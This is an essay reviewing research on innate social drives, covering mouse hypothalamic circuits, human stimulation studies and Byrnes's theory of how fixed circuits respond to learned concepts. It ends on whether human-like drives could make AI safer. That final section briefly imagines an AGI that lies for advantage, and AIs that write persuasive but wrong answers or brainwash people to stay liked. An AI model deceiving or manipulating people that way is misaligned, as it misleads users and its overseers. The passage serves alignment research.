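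The group then recorded activity in the medial preoptic nucleus, at the front of the hypothalamus. Some cells were active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when a companion arrived, and others did the reverse. Food, pups and hanging by the tail did not have the same effects. The cells active during isolation were more active in FVB mice, which show a strong rebound, than in C57 mice, which show a moderate one.

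Optogenetics showed that the cells affect behaviour. When Liu and colleagues switched on the isolation cells in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact and avoided a chamber where the light came on. Silencing these cells in isolated mice reduced the rebound. Switching on the reunion cells also reduced it, as if the mice had already had enough company, and the mice preferred a chamber where these cells were switched on. Silencing the reunion cells had no clear effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the cells, or that the brain has other ways of detecting when a mouse has had enough contact. Most of these tests used six to eleven mice.

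When researchers stimulated only the isolation cells' branches to the lateral habenula, a region that handles unpleasant experiences, mice avoided the place where they received the stimulation but did not seek more company. Stimulating the branches to the arcuate nucleus made mice eat less but did not cause avoidance. What people would call loneliness therefore seems, in mice, to be several effects that researchers can produce separately.

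The group also worked out much of what the circuit responds to. After three days, mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider rebounded as strongly as mice housed alone. Mice that could not detect pheromones behaved normally, but a drug that dulled touch prolonged the rebound. Isolated FVB mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and after 30 trips through the cloth tunnel they sought less company. In recordings from a small number of cells, passing through the cloth inhibited more than 90 per cent of the isolation cells and excited about 35 per cent of the reunion cells. C57 mice showed no preference for the cloth, so touch may matter less in some strains.

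Work on this circuit is the closest researchers have come to writing down part of a social reward function. In FVB mice, the circuit uses touch as a proxy for company, so a piece of cloth partly satisfies the need. But a mouse can seek contact because isolation is unpleasant, without caring how the other mouse is doing.

Dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, in the brainstem, also take part. Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016), in *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, isolated male mice for 24 hours and found stronger excitatory connections onto these neurons. Moving a group of mice to a new cage together did not have this effect. Activating the neurons made mice spend more time near another mouse, but mice avoided a place where they had been stimulated alone. Silencing the neurons reduced sociability in isolated mice but not in mice that had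 company.

The strengthening was greater in isolated mice that had previously lived with more cagemates, and the effects of switching the neurons on or off varied with a mouse's social rank. The drive to seek company can therefore vary in strength, even if the genome specifies the circuit. Byrnes could treat these changes as adjustable settings, as he does the changes in mice that win fights.

Later work has also begun to separate this state into its components. According to the review *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, neurons that connect to one part of the amygdala promote sociability, while those that connect to another part regulate negative feelings. *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state* (Lee, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) also reports that separate pathways produce different aspects of the state.

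### Mating

David Anderson's laboratory studied how a male mouse moves from courting to mounting. Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025), in *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, switched on a group of cells in the medial preoptic area, the region that includes Liu's isolation and reunion cells. The males sang ultrasonic courtship songs whether or not another animal was there, but they mounted only when an animal or object was present. They mounted females, other males, a ball and a toy mouse. They still mounted in darkness, but not when their faces were numbed. If the stimulation ended before the male touched the object, he did not mount it.

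To find where the brain combines the drive with the touch, the researchers held mice still while a robotic arm brought a dummy to their faces. They recorded 2,300 neurons in nine brain regions of 14 mice. In one small region of the thalamus, the parvocellular subparafascicular nucleus, about 40 per cent of neurons responded more strongly to drive and touch together than to either alone, compared with 5 to 15 per cent elsewhere. Most of these neurons were superadditive, meaning that their firing increased more for both together than the sum of the increases for each alone.

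The preoptic cells cause this by inhibiting local cells that normally inhibit the thalamic neurons. Touch signals from the face then excite the thalamic neurons directly. When Salay and colleagues silenced the thalamic neurons in seven males, the animals sang and investigated females as much as usual, but only one mounted and none copulated. All seven control males mounted and copulated. Activating the neurons as a male approached a female made mounting more likely, but it never made him mount an object. The neurons also responded less to the same female just after the male had ejaculated.

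In Asterisk, Marblestone cites this circuit as support for Byrnes's theory, though he says the theory is far from validated in its details. The experiments are good evidence that the hypothalamus sets a sexual drive state, but weaker evidence about reward, because the thalamic neurons control when an innate action begins and the researchers did not test whether males would learn anything new to activate them. In that respect, the gate resembles a reflex that works only when the animal is in the right state.

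### Parenting

Parenting is the mouse drive closest to concern for another animal's welfare. Female mice that have never mated carry stray pups back to the nest, whereas inexperienced males often attack or kill them. A male that has mated and lived with a female starts to retrieve pups too, according to *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior*.

In 2014 Wu and colleagues linked this behaviour to preoptic neurons that make galanin, a small signalling molecule. According to the review *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, destroying these neurons severely impaired parenting in both sexes. Activating them in inexperienced males suppressed attacks on pups without any training, which fits the idea that experience adjusts an innate circuit.

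The preoptic area contains many such groups of cells close together. In 2018, Moffitt, Dulac and colleagues mapped its cell types by gene activity and position, and Liu's group later used the map to identify the isolation and reunion cells as two distinct types. The drives also affect one another. In *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025) found that hunger and the stage of the reproductive cycle both act on preoptic neurons to influence aggression towards pups. Studying each drive separately would therefore not fully explain how an animal treats its young.

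The same kind of cell can also do different jobs in different species. *Male-predominant galanin mediates androgen-dependent aggressive chases in medaka* (Yamashita, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2020) describes a group of preoptic galanin neurons that, in this small fish, occurs almost only in males. Males that could not make galanin chased rivals far less. Galanin marks parenting neurons in mice but is involved in aggression in medaka, so researchers cannot infer what a human cell does from the genes it shares with a mouse cell.

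### What switching cells on and off can prove

The psychiatrist Jules Masserman raised an early objection to experiments like these. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, describes how he passed electric current into the hypothalamus of cats and saw what looked like emotional reactions. The reactions stopped as soon as the current did, and a cat drinking milk kept drinking through them. He concluded that they had no more emotional value than the twitch of a stimulated muscle. He also saw emotional behaviour in cats after removing their hypothalamus.

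The newer experiments answer part of Masserman's objection. Mice ate for tens of minutes after the light on their hunger cells had gone off, pressed levers for food, and avoided places where their isolation cells had been active, none of which can be explained as muscle twitches. The mating experiments are more open to the objection, since a male that mounts a ball is behaving almost mechanically.

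If switching on a group of cells produces a behaviour, their activity can cause that behaviour, at least when many of them are made to fire together. Linking the cells to a reward function also requires evidence that their activity changes what the animal learns to seek or avoid. Liu's and Matthews's tests of which places mice prefer come closer to providing this evidence than counts of social contacts do, because a mouse might seek contact for many reasons.

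Silencing has a different weakness. It can show that an adult animal depends on certain cells, but not that only those cells could do the work. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, destroying hunger neurons in newborn mice barely affects their feeding, while adult mice starve to death without them. The young brain apparently develops another way to produce hunger. A circuit that looks indispensable in an adult may therefore be only one of several that evolution or early development could have used.

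Neither method shows by itself that a circuit is innate, because the mice were adults, or nearly so, with weeks of experience. The better evidence is that researchers find cells with the same genetic markers in the same place in one mouse after another. Finding the cells that carry a signal also does not reveal the rule that determines its size. For loneliness, researchers know that isolation raises the signal over hours and days and that touch lowers it, but they have no equation that predicts how lonely a given mouse will be. Someone building a reward function would need that rule more than the list of cells.

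### The human hypothalamus

Researchers cannot ethically put light-sensitive proteins into healthy people's brains, so human evidence comes mainly from patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Parvizi, Veit and colleagues (2022), in *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus*, studied one such patient, with electrodes at 170 sites. Stimulation near the ventromedial hypothalamus provokes attacks in animals, but this patient felt profound shame, sadness and fear, with no anger. The effect varied with the dose, and the researchers checked it against sham stimulation, in which they delivered no current.

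Shame is a social emotion, so the case appears to connect the hypothalamus directly with human social life. Chen and Macosko cite it, along with cases in which stimulating the human midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair and extreme generosity, as evidence that the steering subsystem works as a reward function. But Parvizi and colleagues also found that single pulses to the hypothalamus produced responses in the amygdala, the hippocampus and several areas of cortex, so the feeling of shame may have depended on all of these. The result comes from one person, and it does not show what the hypothalamus normally responds to in producing shame.

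Stimulating the brain outside the hypothalamus can also change how people feel. In *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, stimulating seven sites in three patients brought on low mood. All seven were in the hippocampus or the insula, a fold of the cortex, and Byrnes counts both regions as parts of the learning subsystem. But a current may enter a widespread network at many points, so evoking a feeling at a site doesn't prove that the drive behind it is there. These results therefore don't show that some human drives lie outside the steering subsystem, and the hypothalamic cases are weaker evidence for the same reason.

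Cell maps of the human hypothalamus allow a more systematic comparison with mice. Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, measured gene activity in 433,369 cell nuclei from 11 donors. They sorted the neurons into 413 clusters and found no mouse equivalent for 131 of them (32 per cent). Some of the mismatch arose because the human and mouse samples did not cover exactly the same tissue, but in an area that both covered well, 30 of 91 human clusters still had no match.

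Mice differ from people even in the neurons that control hunger, the drive researchers have learned most about from mice. Human AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, matched the mouse ones fairly well and shared the receptor for ghrelin. The neurons that suppress appetite differed more. In people, the main group carries both the receptor for leptin and the receptor that the weight-loss drug semaglutide acts on, whereas in mice these receptors are found on two separate groups of cells.

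The human map is also still changing. *Transcriptome profiling of human hypothalamic agouti-related protein and proopiomelanocortin neurons*, published in August 2026, puts one type of appetite-suppressing neuron at about 15 per cent of such cells, while the 2025 map implied nearly 5 per cent. Neither was a study of social behaviour. Some of the human clusters with no match in mice may shape human social instincts, but gene activity alone cannot identify them.

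### From mice to guilt and fairness

Some human social drives probably resemble those of mice. People suffer from isolation too, and according to *Oxytocin neurons mediate the effect of social isolation via the VTA circuits*, brief isolation activates regions of the human midbrain. An account of human loneliness or parental love could reasonably start with the preoptic area.

Guilt and fairness are harder to study in mice. Researchers have no accepted way to tell whether a mouse feels guilty, so they cannot use mice to search for the cells responsible. Human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees, whose lineage separated from ours about six million years ago. If Chen and Macosko are right that steering regions keep gaining new cell types, other species are risky substitutes for humans in studying the part of the brain that matters most for this research. This is a reason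 to study human tissue directly, but researchers can learn from preserved tissue only which cells a person had, not what those cells made the person want.

Guilt and resentment also have different inputs from the mouse circuits described here, which all respond to something the hypothalamus or brainstem can receive without the cortex, such as touch, a hormone or a smell. People feel guilty because they believe they have wronged someone, and resent an unfair division because they have compared the shares. No touch or smell reliably accompanies either judgment. If innate drives lie behind these feelings, the circuits involved must somehow respond to what a person has learned and is thinking, and none of the mouse experiments shows how.

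## How fixed circuits could respond to learned concepts

Suppose a young researcher makes an elementary mistake in front of a colleague whose work she admires, and feels ashamed. Marblestone uses a similar example in Asterisk. On Byrnes's account, much of the shame comes from her steering subsystem, which responds to the mistake with a negative reward. But her genes don't encode concepts like "colleague" or "scientific reputation". She learned them, and they exist in her brain only as patterns of activity in the cortex, not in the brainstem.

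### The symbol grounding problem

Marblestone and Byrnes treat this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how symbols inside a thinking system come to refer to things in the world. Byrnes asks the narrower question of how a fixed circuit can react to a concept when the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent it. He compares the cortex's knowledge to a huge database whose entries have no labels. The large-scale wiring gives some hints, since activity in one area probably concerns sound and activity in another probably concerns sight. But learning that one acquaintance finds you attractive can feel completely different from learning that another does, even though both pieces of news are built from the same kinds of data.

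In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes rejects two quick answers. The genome cannot wire the right neurons to the right drive, any more than it can wire a mouse's visual cortex to its escape reflex. Saying that the brain learns the connection is not enough either, because a learning algorithm needs a signal indicating which reaction would have been correct. He admits there may be no solution, which would mean that the cortex cannot learn from scratch. The problem is easier for psychologists who believe in innate social concepts, so it is only as hard as Byrnes makes it if he is right that the cortex learns from scratch.

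### From a detector to a prediction

Byrnes explains his solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), starting with fear of spiders because it is simpler than shame. The brainstem contains a crude detector for small skittering things, which reacts to centipedes and harmless spiders but misses a venomous spider that keeps still. When the detector fires, the heart speeds up and the person turns to look.

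A thought assessor then learns to predict that reaction from whatever the cortex is representing at the time. Byrnes does not commit himself to an equation, but the simplest learning rule of this kind is:

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(s − p)xᵢ

Each x is the activity of one input from the cortex, and each w is the strength of its connection. p is the predicted reaction, s is the reaction the steering subsystem produced, and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose someone twice meets a spider in a cellar, with x = 1 for both "spider" and "cellar", s = 1 and η = 0.25. Both connections start at 0 and rise to 0.25 and then to 0.375. On a third visit there is no spider and no fright, so s = 0, and the "cellar" connection falls to about 0.28 while the "spider" connection stays at 0.375. The assessor now links fright more strongly to "spider" than to "cellar", though nobody told it in advance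 which input meant "spider".

While the reward-learning rule described earlier predicts how much reward will follow, a thought assessor predicts one particular reaction, such as goosebumps or crying. Marblestone reports that Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of these assessors. Byrnes places most of them in the amygdala and nearby parts of the striatum. Experiments support this kind of learning for simple cues. A rat that hears a tone before each electric shock soon freezes at the tone alone, and the learning depends on its amygdala. The claim that the same machinery handles a concept as abstract as professional reputation is an inference.

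Once trained, the assessor responds to anything the cortex represents in a similar way, including a friend's remark that there is a spider behind you. Byrnes proposes that its prediction can then set off the innate reaction by itself. *Social drives 1* (2025) explains why the prediction has to feed into the reward and not just into the person's expectations. If only a visible spider produced a negative reward, someone who saw one and shut their eyes would feel better, and would soon learn to treat hidden spiders as harmless. If the assessor's output counts towards the reward, the thought of a hidden spider stays unpleasant and the person keeps avoiding the spider. In human brains, then, a thought alone can produce a reward, as when someone realises an hour late that a puzzling remark was a compliment and feels pleased.

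An assessor could easily learn the wrong association. If the spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a singer, the rule above would connect the fright to the singer. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider and by letting the assessor learn only while the person attends to what is in front of them. He describes the part of his account that covers the detectors and thought assessors as "rock-solid". He is less sure about the control of attention, and he does not know which chemical signals would carry it out.

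For social instincts, the detectors respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and touch. Byrnes proposes that they all switch on a single signal, which he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (another member of the same species). Thought assessors would also let the signal come on when a person thinks of someone who is absent. He has good reason to think such detectors exist, since nearly all animals treat their own kind differently from everything else, but the single shared signal is a guess. He would look for it first in the medial preoptic area, where Liu and colleagues found the cells that make mice seek company.

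### Laughter, from tickling to a joke

Byrnes worked through the case of laughter to prepare for harder ones. Many biologists think laughter began as a signal that a fight is only play. Young animals benefit from practising fights, but a practice fight can turn into a real one, so it helps if each animal can show that it means no harm. *Laughing Rats?* (Panksepp and Burgdorf, 2022, a reprint of a much earlier article) describes young rats that chirp at a pitch too high for people to hear when an experimenter tickles them. Frightening the rats, for example with sudden bright lights, stops the chirping.

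In *A Theory of Laughter* (2023), Byrnes proposes a rule that a small group of cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem could carry out. The cells would trigger laughter when there is some evidence of danger and, at the same time, stronger evidence of safety. He later replaced "danger" and "safety" with "high stakes" and "low stakes", because asking someone on a date can make the heart race without being dangerous.

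Tickling satisfies the rule with almost no help from the cortex. An unexpected touch on the neck or belly, where a real attacker could do harm, sets off a startle. Knowing that the person is a friend supplies the stronger evidence of safety. People cannot tickle themselves because they expect the touch and so do not startle. If the tickling becomes too intense, the danger signal outweighs the safety signal, and people push the hand away.

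Conversation works through learned concepts. Confusion, embarrassment and broken taboos can all raise the heart rate, and thought assessors would pass those reactions to the same cells. Most everyday laughter has little to do with humour. The psychologist Robert Provine's assistants listened to people chatting in public and found that a typical comment before a laugh was "I'll see you guys later!" They judged only 10 to 20 per cent of the comments just before a laugh to be even remotely funny.

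A joke involves no touch and no attacker, so the alarm and safety signals must both come from thoughts. Byrnes's example is the joke that won a survey to find the world's funniest. A hunter phones the emergency services to say that his friend has collapsed and is dead. The operator tells him to first make sure his friend is dead, and a shot rings out. The instruction means "check" in an emergency call but "finish him off" on a hunt. Byrnes thinks the listener's mind flips between the two readings several times a second. Bodily arousal takes a second or two to fade, so the alarm from one reading is still present when the safety signal from the other arrives.

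This explanation is ingenious but too flexible. Byrnes assigns alarm to the emergency call and safety to the hunt, but the hunt reading, in which a man shoots his friend, does not seem safer. Puns seem to involve no stakes, and the rule covers them only because he counts confusion as a source of arousal. He also dropped a third condition, that the laugher must be in a social situation, after an autistic reader found that it did not match their experience. He expects critics to accuse him of special pleading and admits they would have a point.

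The evidence for this account is better for rats at play than for people hearing jokes. Rats whose cortex has been removed still play much as other rats do, so the steering subsystem can apparently run play without it. Marblestone writes that researchers have found the laughter circuits in tickled rats. Byrnes, more cautiously, thinks they have found a spot in the brainstem's periaqueductal grey that is involved in producing the rats' chirps, but not the cells that would weigh danger against safety. He suggests using a tracer that travels backwards along nerve fibres from that spot to find which cells control it. *Evolution of laughter from play* independently suggests that laughter spread from physical play to things people see and hear, though it explains laughter as a way of pointing out an incongruity that might have threatened survival. Neither proposal shows that a joke reaches the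 brainstem through thought assessors.

### Sharing another person's feelings

Shame and compassion, unlike reactions to spiders or tickling, require a person to register what somebody else feels. Byrnes thinks the brain gets this information by briefly using the same machinery it uses for its own feelings.

He supposes that at least two thought assessors predict bodily arousal from different inputs. One uses what a person sees. If a bullying boss has made many past conversations stressful, this assessor learns to predict arousal whenever the boss walks in. The other uses the cortex's representation of how the person's own body feels, and learns the almost trivial association between feeling tense and being tense.

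Byrnes proposes that when the conspecific signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. The cortex's representation of feelings can then settle on whatever fits the rest of its current activity, which is about the boss. If the boss looks worried, the representation becomes one of worry. The assessor responds as it would to the person's own worry, and the steering subsystem receives a signal it can use. Because the conspecific signal is on, the steering subsystem can treat the worry as somebody else's.

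The assessor must not learn during that moment. Otherwise it would learn that the boss's worry does not predict arousal in the observer, and it would stop responding. So the mechanism needs control over learning as well as attention.

Byrnes concludes that social instincts should react only to what other people seem to feel, and never directly to what they see or think, which researchers could test. The steering subsystem has its own signals for pain, goosebumps and arousal, so it can respond to a report that someone else is feeling them. It can't respond in the same way to a report that the boss is looking at a saxophone, because it has no matching signal.

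This step is conjecture. Nobody has observed the brief withdrawal of attention, and Byrnes argues that people cannot reliably notice mental shifts that last a fraction of a second. So although much of his other evidence comes from everyday experience, introspection cannot confirm this step.

### Compassion, spite and approval

Byrnes next proposes a circuit that turns another person's apparent feelings into reward. He draws it as a diagram, but its simplest form is a product:

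R = c × a × f × p

R is the reward. The term c is 1 when the conspecific signal is on and 0 otherwise. The term p is how pleased the other person seems, and it is negative if they seem to be suffering. The friend-or-enemy setting, f, is positive for people one feels allied with and negative for enemies. The term a is the jolt of arousal that comes with noticing the person, and it tracks how much the encounter matters.

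Suppose someone is in pain, so p = −2, and a = 1. If that person is a friend (f = 1), the reward is −2, and the observer will want the pain to stop. If the person is an enemy (f = −1), the reward is +2, and the observer will enjoy the pain. One circuit would produce both compassion and spite. A neighbour and a boss may have the same positive f, but a is larger for the boss, so the boss's moods matter more to the observer.

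Byrnes leaves the friend-or-enemy setting mostly unexplained. He suggests that it depends partly on whether thinking about a person coincides with something good, such as being fed when hungry. He expects it to involve two groups of cells in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do, but he has not identified either group.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the observer.

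| | Thinking about the observer | Thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval Reward: pleasure at being thought well of | Sympathy Reward: pleasure at the friend's wellbeing |
| **Enemy** | Provocation Reward: pleasure at upsetting the enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: pleasure at the enemy's misfortune |

Sympathy Reward follows directly from the product above, and thought assessors extend it to friends who are far away. Because a friend's suffering hurts, a person can relieve the feeling by helping, but also by ignoring the suffering or learning to see the sufferer as unimportant, an enemy, or hardly a person.

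Approval Reward is harder to derive, because the circuit does not represent what the other person is pleased about. In Byrnes's account, the circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face the observer or says "hey". At those moments, the other person is nearly always thinking about the observer, so if they look delighted, they are probably delighted with the observer. Over thousands of such encounters, the observer's brain connects the reward with being liked, and the observer comes to want to be liked for its own sake. If so, evolution would not have needed to build a separate drive for status.

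This could explain the researcher's shame. The admired colleague can affect her career, so a is large. She regards the colleague as a friend, and the colleague's face switches on the conspecific signal. When the colleague winces, p is negative, and she receives a strong negative reward while she is thinking about her mistake. Later, alone, she can feel the shame again by imagining the wince. The circuit would respond the same way if the colleague were wincing at a toothache, and only learning over many occasions can distinguish the two cases.

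In this account, admiration affects the desire for approval only indirectly. Byrnes used to think that people want approval in proportion to how much they admire the person giving it. He now thinks the strength of this desire depends on how high the stakes feel, so a boss whom someone only mildly likes can still provoke a strong reaction.

If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for approval, Byrnes also has to explain why some people crave approval but show little compassion. He suggests that people with weak arousal respond only to strong stimuli such as eye contact, so they get most of their reward when somebody is looking at them. They would then want approval more than other people's happiness. He thinks many autistic people show the reverse, because eye contact is so intense for them that they avoid it. He says he has not checked the prediction about weak arousal, so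 a sceptic could start by testing it.

The account fits guilt better than fairness. A person who has hurt a friend would receive negative reward from the friend's pain and from the friend's anger. The circuit has no input for comparing shares, so it does not directly explain resentment at an unequal division. Byrnes could say that resentment starts when somebody's choice makes one's life worse and so shifts one's view of them towards "enemy", but he has not worked out how that would happen. He describes his examples of particular social instincts as much more speculative than the rest, and "oversimplified at best".

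Animal studies offer limited support. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed a trapped companion only if they were friendly towards it. These results fit a friend-or-enemy setting. But he points out that the rats might find contented squeaks rewarding, which would not require sharing feelings. He found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike.

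### Hands and gaze

The best demonstration that a crude innate signal can teach a sophisticated concept is a computer program that Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman published in 2012. Marblestone cites it as a forerunner of Byrnes's idea. The researchers wanted to know how infants learn to recognise hands, which vary widely in appearance, and to tell where another person is looking, which depends on subtle cues.

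Their program began with a detector for "mover" events, in which one thing touches another and makes it move. The mover is usually a hand, so the program treats each mover as an example of a hand and learns from these examples what hands look like. It then uses the same events to learn about gaze, since people tend to look at an object as they take hold of it. According to the Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts*, the program captures an image of the face at the start of each mover event and learns to associate it with the direction of the contact. It could then estimate gaze direction in pictures of people it had not seen, with accuracy close to that of adults. According to lecture slides from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, the test used 700 images of eight people, and the program was tested each time on a person left out of its training.

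The program shows that this kind of teaching can work, but it cannot show that infants learn this way. It also assumes that a face detector already exists. *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* reports that psychologists still dispute whether infants' early preference for face-like patterns is innate. Other researchers have criticised the methods behind a claim that even foetuses have this preference.

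*Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* offers a different explanation for gaze, concluding that simple learning may be enough if the infant's surroundings are sufficiently orderly. Its experiments confirmed a prediction, derived from a robot, that infants would follow gaze with different accuracy horizontally and vertically. Neither explanation needs an innate concept of attention or intention. The program also covers only part of Byrnes's proposal. In it, an innate signal teaches the learner about hands, but the learned concept never feeds back into a fixed circuit to change the reward.

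### Songbirds, alone and in company

Songbirds provide better evidence for that return path. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises until his song matches it. He gets no food or mate for improving the match. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) notes that such a learner must somehow construct an internal reward function. The genome cannot specify the target song, because that song depends on which tutor the bird hears.

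In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons respond to that standard. While a finch sang, a computer sometimes played a 50-millisecond burst of song-like sound over one chosen syllable, so that the bird heard what sounded like his own mistake. Of the 125 neurons they recorded in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, 17 reacted. Their firing fell by an average of 75 per cent after a distorted syllable and rose by 77 per cent when the distortion might have come but did not.

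The rise in firing depended on expectation. When the computer distorted a syllable about half the time, hearing it undistorted raised firing by 67 per cent. When the computer distorted it a fifth of the time, the rise was 22 per cent. When the birds were silent and heard recordings of the same songs, the neurons' firing did not differ between distorted and undistorted syllables. The value of a sound therefore depended on what the bird was trying to sing.

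This is good evidence that an animal's dopamine signal can depend on something it has learned. Marblestone interprets the signal as the output of something like a thought assessor, which judges how well the song matches the tutor's. Gadagkar and colleagues say that nobody knows how the signal is constructed. They mention one possible source, a region of auditory cortex that connects to the ventral tegmental area and reacts to the distortions only while the bird sings. If the comparison happens there, the learning subsystem does most of the computation for this reward, and the steering subsystem may contribute little.

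Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, measured dopamine in Area X, the part of the striatum that specialises in song. Their score for how differently dopamine responded to distorted and undistorted syllables averaged 7.4 when males sang alone and 3.4 when they sang to a female. About half of the average difference therefore remained during courtship, though Marblestone describes the error signals as suppressed. Thirsty males also tended to ignore a light signalling that water was available during courtship.

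The female's calls raised dopamine in Area X during courtship, with an average response of 4.5 when she called during the male's song and 1.9 when she called at other times. Recorded calls, knocking sounds and bursts of distortion had no reliable effect. A simple detector for female calls would have responded to the recordings, so the signal must depend on something more, perhaps the timing of her replies.

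The finding loosely resembles Approval Reward, since the male's brain treats a response to his own performance as valuable. But the female's response is an audible call, whereas approval in Byrnes's theory depends on inferring what another individual feels. The birds were also adults, so the experiment does not show whether the value of her calls is innate or learned.

Roeser and colleagues also found that song errors hardly affected a part of the striatum next to Area X. They detected error signals in all 19 brain hemispheres they measured in Area X, but in only 2 of 9 in the neighbouring region. Different parts of the learning subsystem can therefore receive different training signals, as Byrnes's many thought assessors require. The division is even finer in fruit flies. Marblestone reports that they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which connects to its own compartments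 of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learned associations. Brains have therefore plausibly trained many separate predictors for a very long time, but these findings don't show whether any of those predictors evolved to respond to another animal's feelings.

### Could social feelings arise without a special circuit?

Some of Byrnes's critics accept that the cortex learns from scratch and doubt only that social feelings need dedicated circuits. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy arises by default in any brain that learns to predict reward. Such a brain has to estimate the value of new situations from their similarity to familiar ones. Being hurt and watching a friend get hurt are similar, so some of the bad feeling about the first should spread to the second. On this view, evolution often had to reduce empathy, for example towards rivals.

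Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the spread would not last. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta. One bite corrects that expectation, and liking tofu does not make adults like feta. Similarly, a baby might at first enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but the sight brings no warm touch, so the learned value should soon disappear. Byrnes accepts that the two situations share neurons permanently. His own theory uses that overlap, but adds a circuit that detects it and a way to stop the assessor from correcting it.

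One commenter suggested that the environment could also produce concern for others, because young social animals depend on others for years, and during that time another's wellbeing predicts their own. Byrnes answered that people drop childhood habits once circumstances change. He had been forbidden to drive all his life, yet he started without hesitation when he was old enough. His reply is a strong objection to the idea that concern for others is only a prediction left over from childhood, but a weaker one to the idea that it comes from a small innate bias combined with years of dependence.

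Fear of strangers shows how hard it can be to choose between the two kinds of explanation. Many small children are happy with adults they know but frightened when a stranger comes close. Byrnes sketches a circuit in which the brainstem detects a nearby adult and produces fear unless thought assessors predict safety and comfort. As an adult keeps being kind, the prediction of safety grows and the fear goes away.

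A commenter on the post proposed that children could learn the same wariness through general systems for reward and threat, with no special circuit. In this account, infants soon find that most objects obey simple rules, such as falling when nobody holds them, but people do not. An unfamiliar person might do anything, so the child expects both good and harm and feels uneasy. With experience, the child sorts people into friends and foes because those categories predict what people will do. Byrnes offered his own version as an exercise and does not insist that human children work that way.

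If unpredictability causes the fear, a toy that moves erratically by itself should frighten a toddler about as much as a stranger does, and a very predictable stranger should frighten the child less. If an innate detector causes it, a human face, voice or touch should affect the child's fear even when the toy is just as unpredictable. Testing these predictions would be practical and would not require finding the cells, though a toddler has already had many months to learn about faces.

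Explanations of compassion need to be tested in animals. Researchers could teach a rat that a light means its companion is getting a treat in another room, out of sight and hearing, and then let the rat press a lever to turn on the light. If the rat finds only its companion's squeaks rewarding, or if its concern is a leftover prediction about its own welfare, pressing should fade as the rat gets neither squeaks nor any benefit to itself. If a thought assessor feeds into a social reward circuit, pressing should last much longer.

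To find the circuit, Byrnes suggests starting with a brainstem detector for members of the same species, tracing where its fibres go, and studying each target in turn. If the cells he predicts exist, they should be active when the animal attends to a companion. Silencing them should end its concern for the companion while leaving its hunger, its fear of pain and its ability to learn about levers intact. If a thorough search found no such cells, the commenters' view would become much more plausible.

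## Would human-like social drives make an AI safer?

Premise 3 is that finding those cells and working out how people come to care about one another would help engineers make advanced AI safe. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines engineers who need this knowledge. A laboratory has built the uncaring brain-like AGI that he fears, and it lies when lying is to its advantage. Other laboratories are a few months to two years behind. The programmers know they have a problem and ask him what reward function to write.

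He has only partial ideas to give them. He favours one plan because the alternatives look worse, but he expects even that plan to fail. He therefore means Premise 3 only as the claim that engineers would have a better chance if they understood human drives.

### Choosing goals or choosing drives

Byrnes describes two routes to an AI with acceptable motives. In the direct one, "controlled AGI", engineers would try to give the AI particular goals, such as designing a better solar cell without harmful side effects or doing whatever its user asks. In the other, "social-instinct AGI", they would choose only its drives and let it develop goals through experience. They could not list those goals in advance, so their confidence would have to come from understanding how drives turn into goals.

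Byrnes has become much more pessimistic about choosing goals directly. He thinks engineers might be able to install a concrete goal that a program can check immediately, but he does not know how they would install one that takes a paragraph of English to describe, such as doing what people would want if they knew more. Simple goals are dangerous in a capable system. If an AI's only goal is that people like its answers, it will write persuasive answers whether or not they are correct. If its goal is that people end up pleased in the long run, it could succeed by brainwashing them. Giving an AI human-like social drives at least has a precedent, since human drives lead some people to be honest and kind.

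Jilk and colleagues had already argued for this route in 2017. They reasoned that if an AI imitates the essential computations of human cognition, people can reasonably use what they know about human behaviour to think about its safety. They suggested that social drives could be the starting point for friendly behaviour, and might also be essential for the AI's mental development. Jilk's later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, proposes building an AI that is brain-like throughout and raising it much like a child, in a caring environment.

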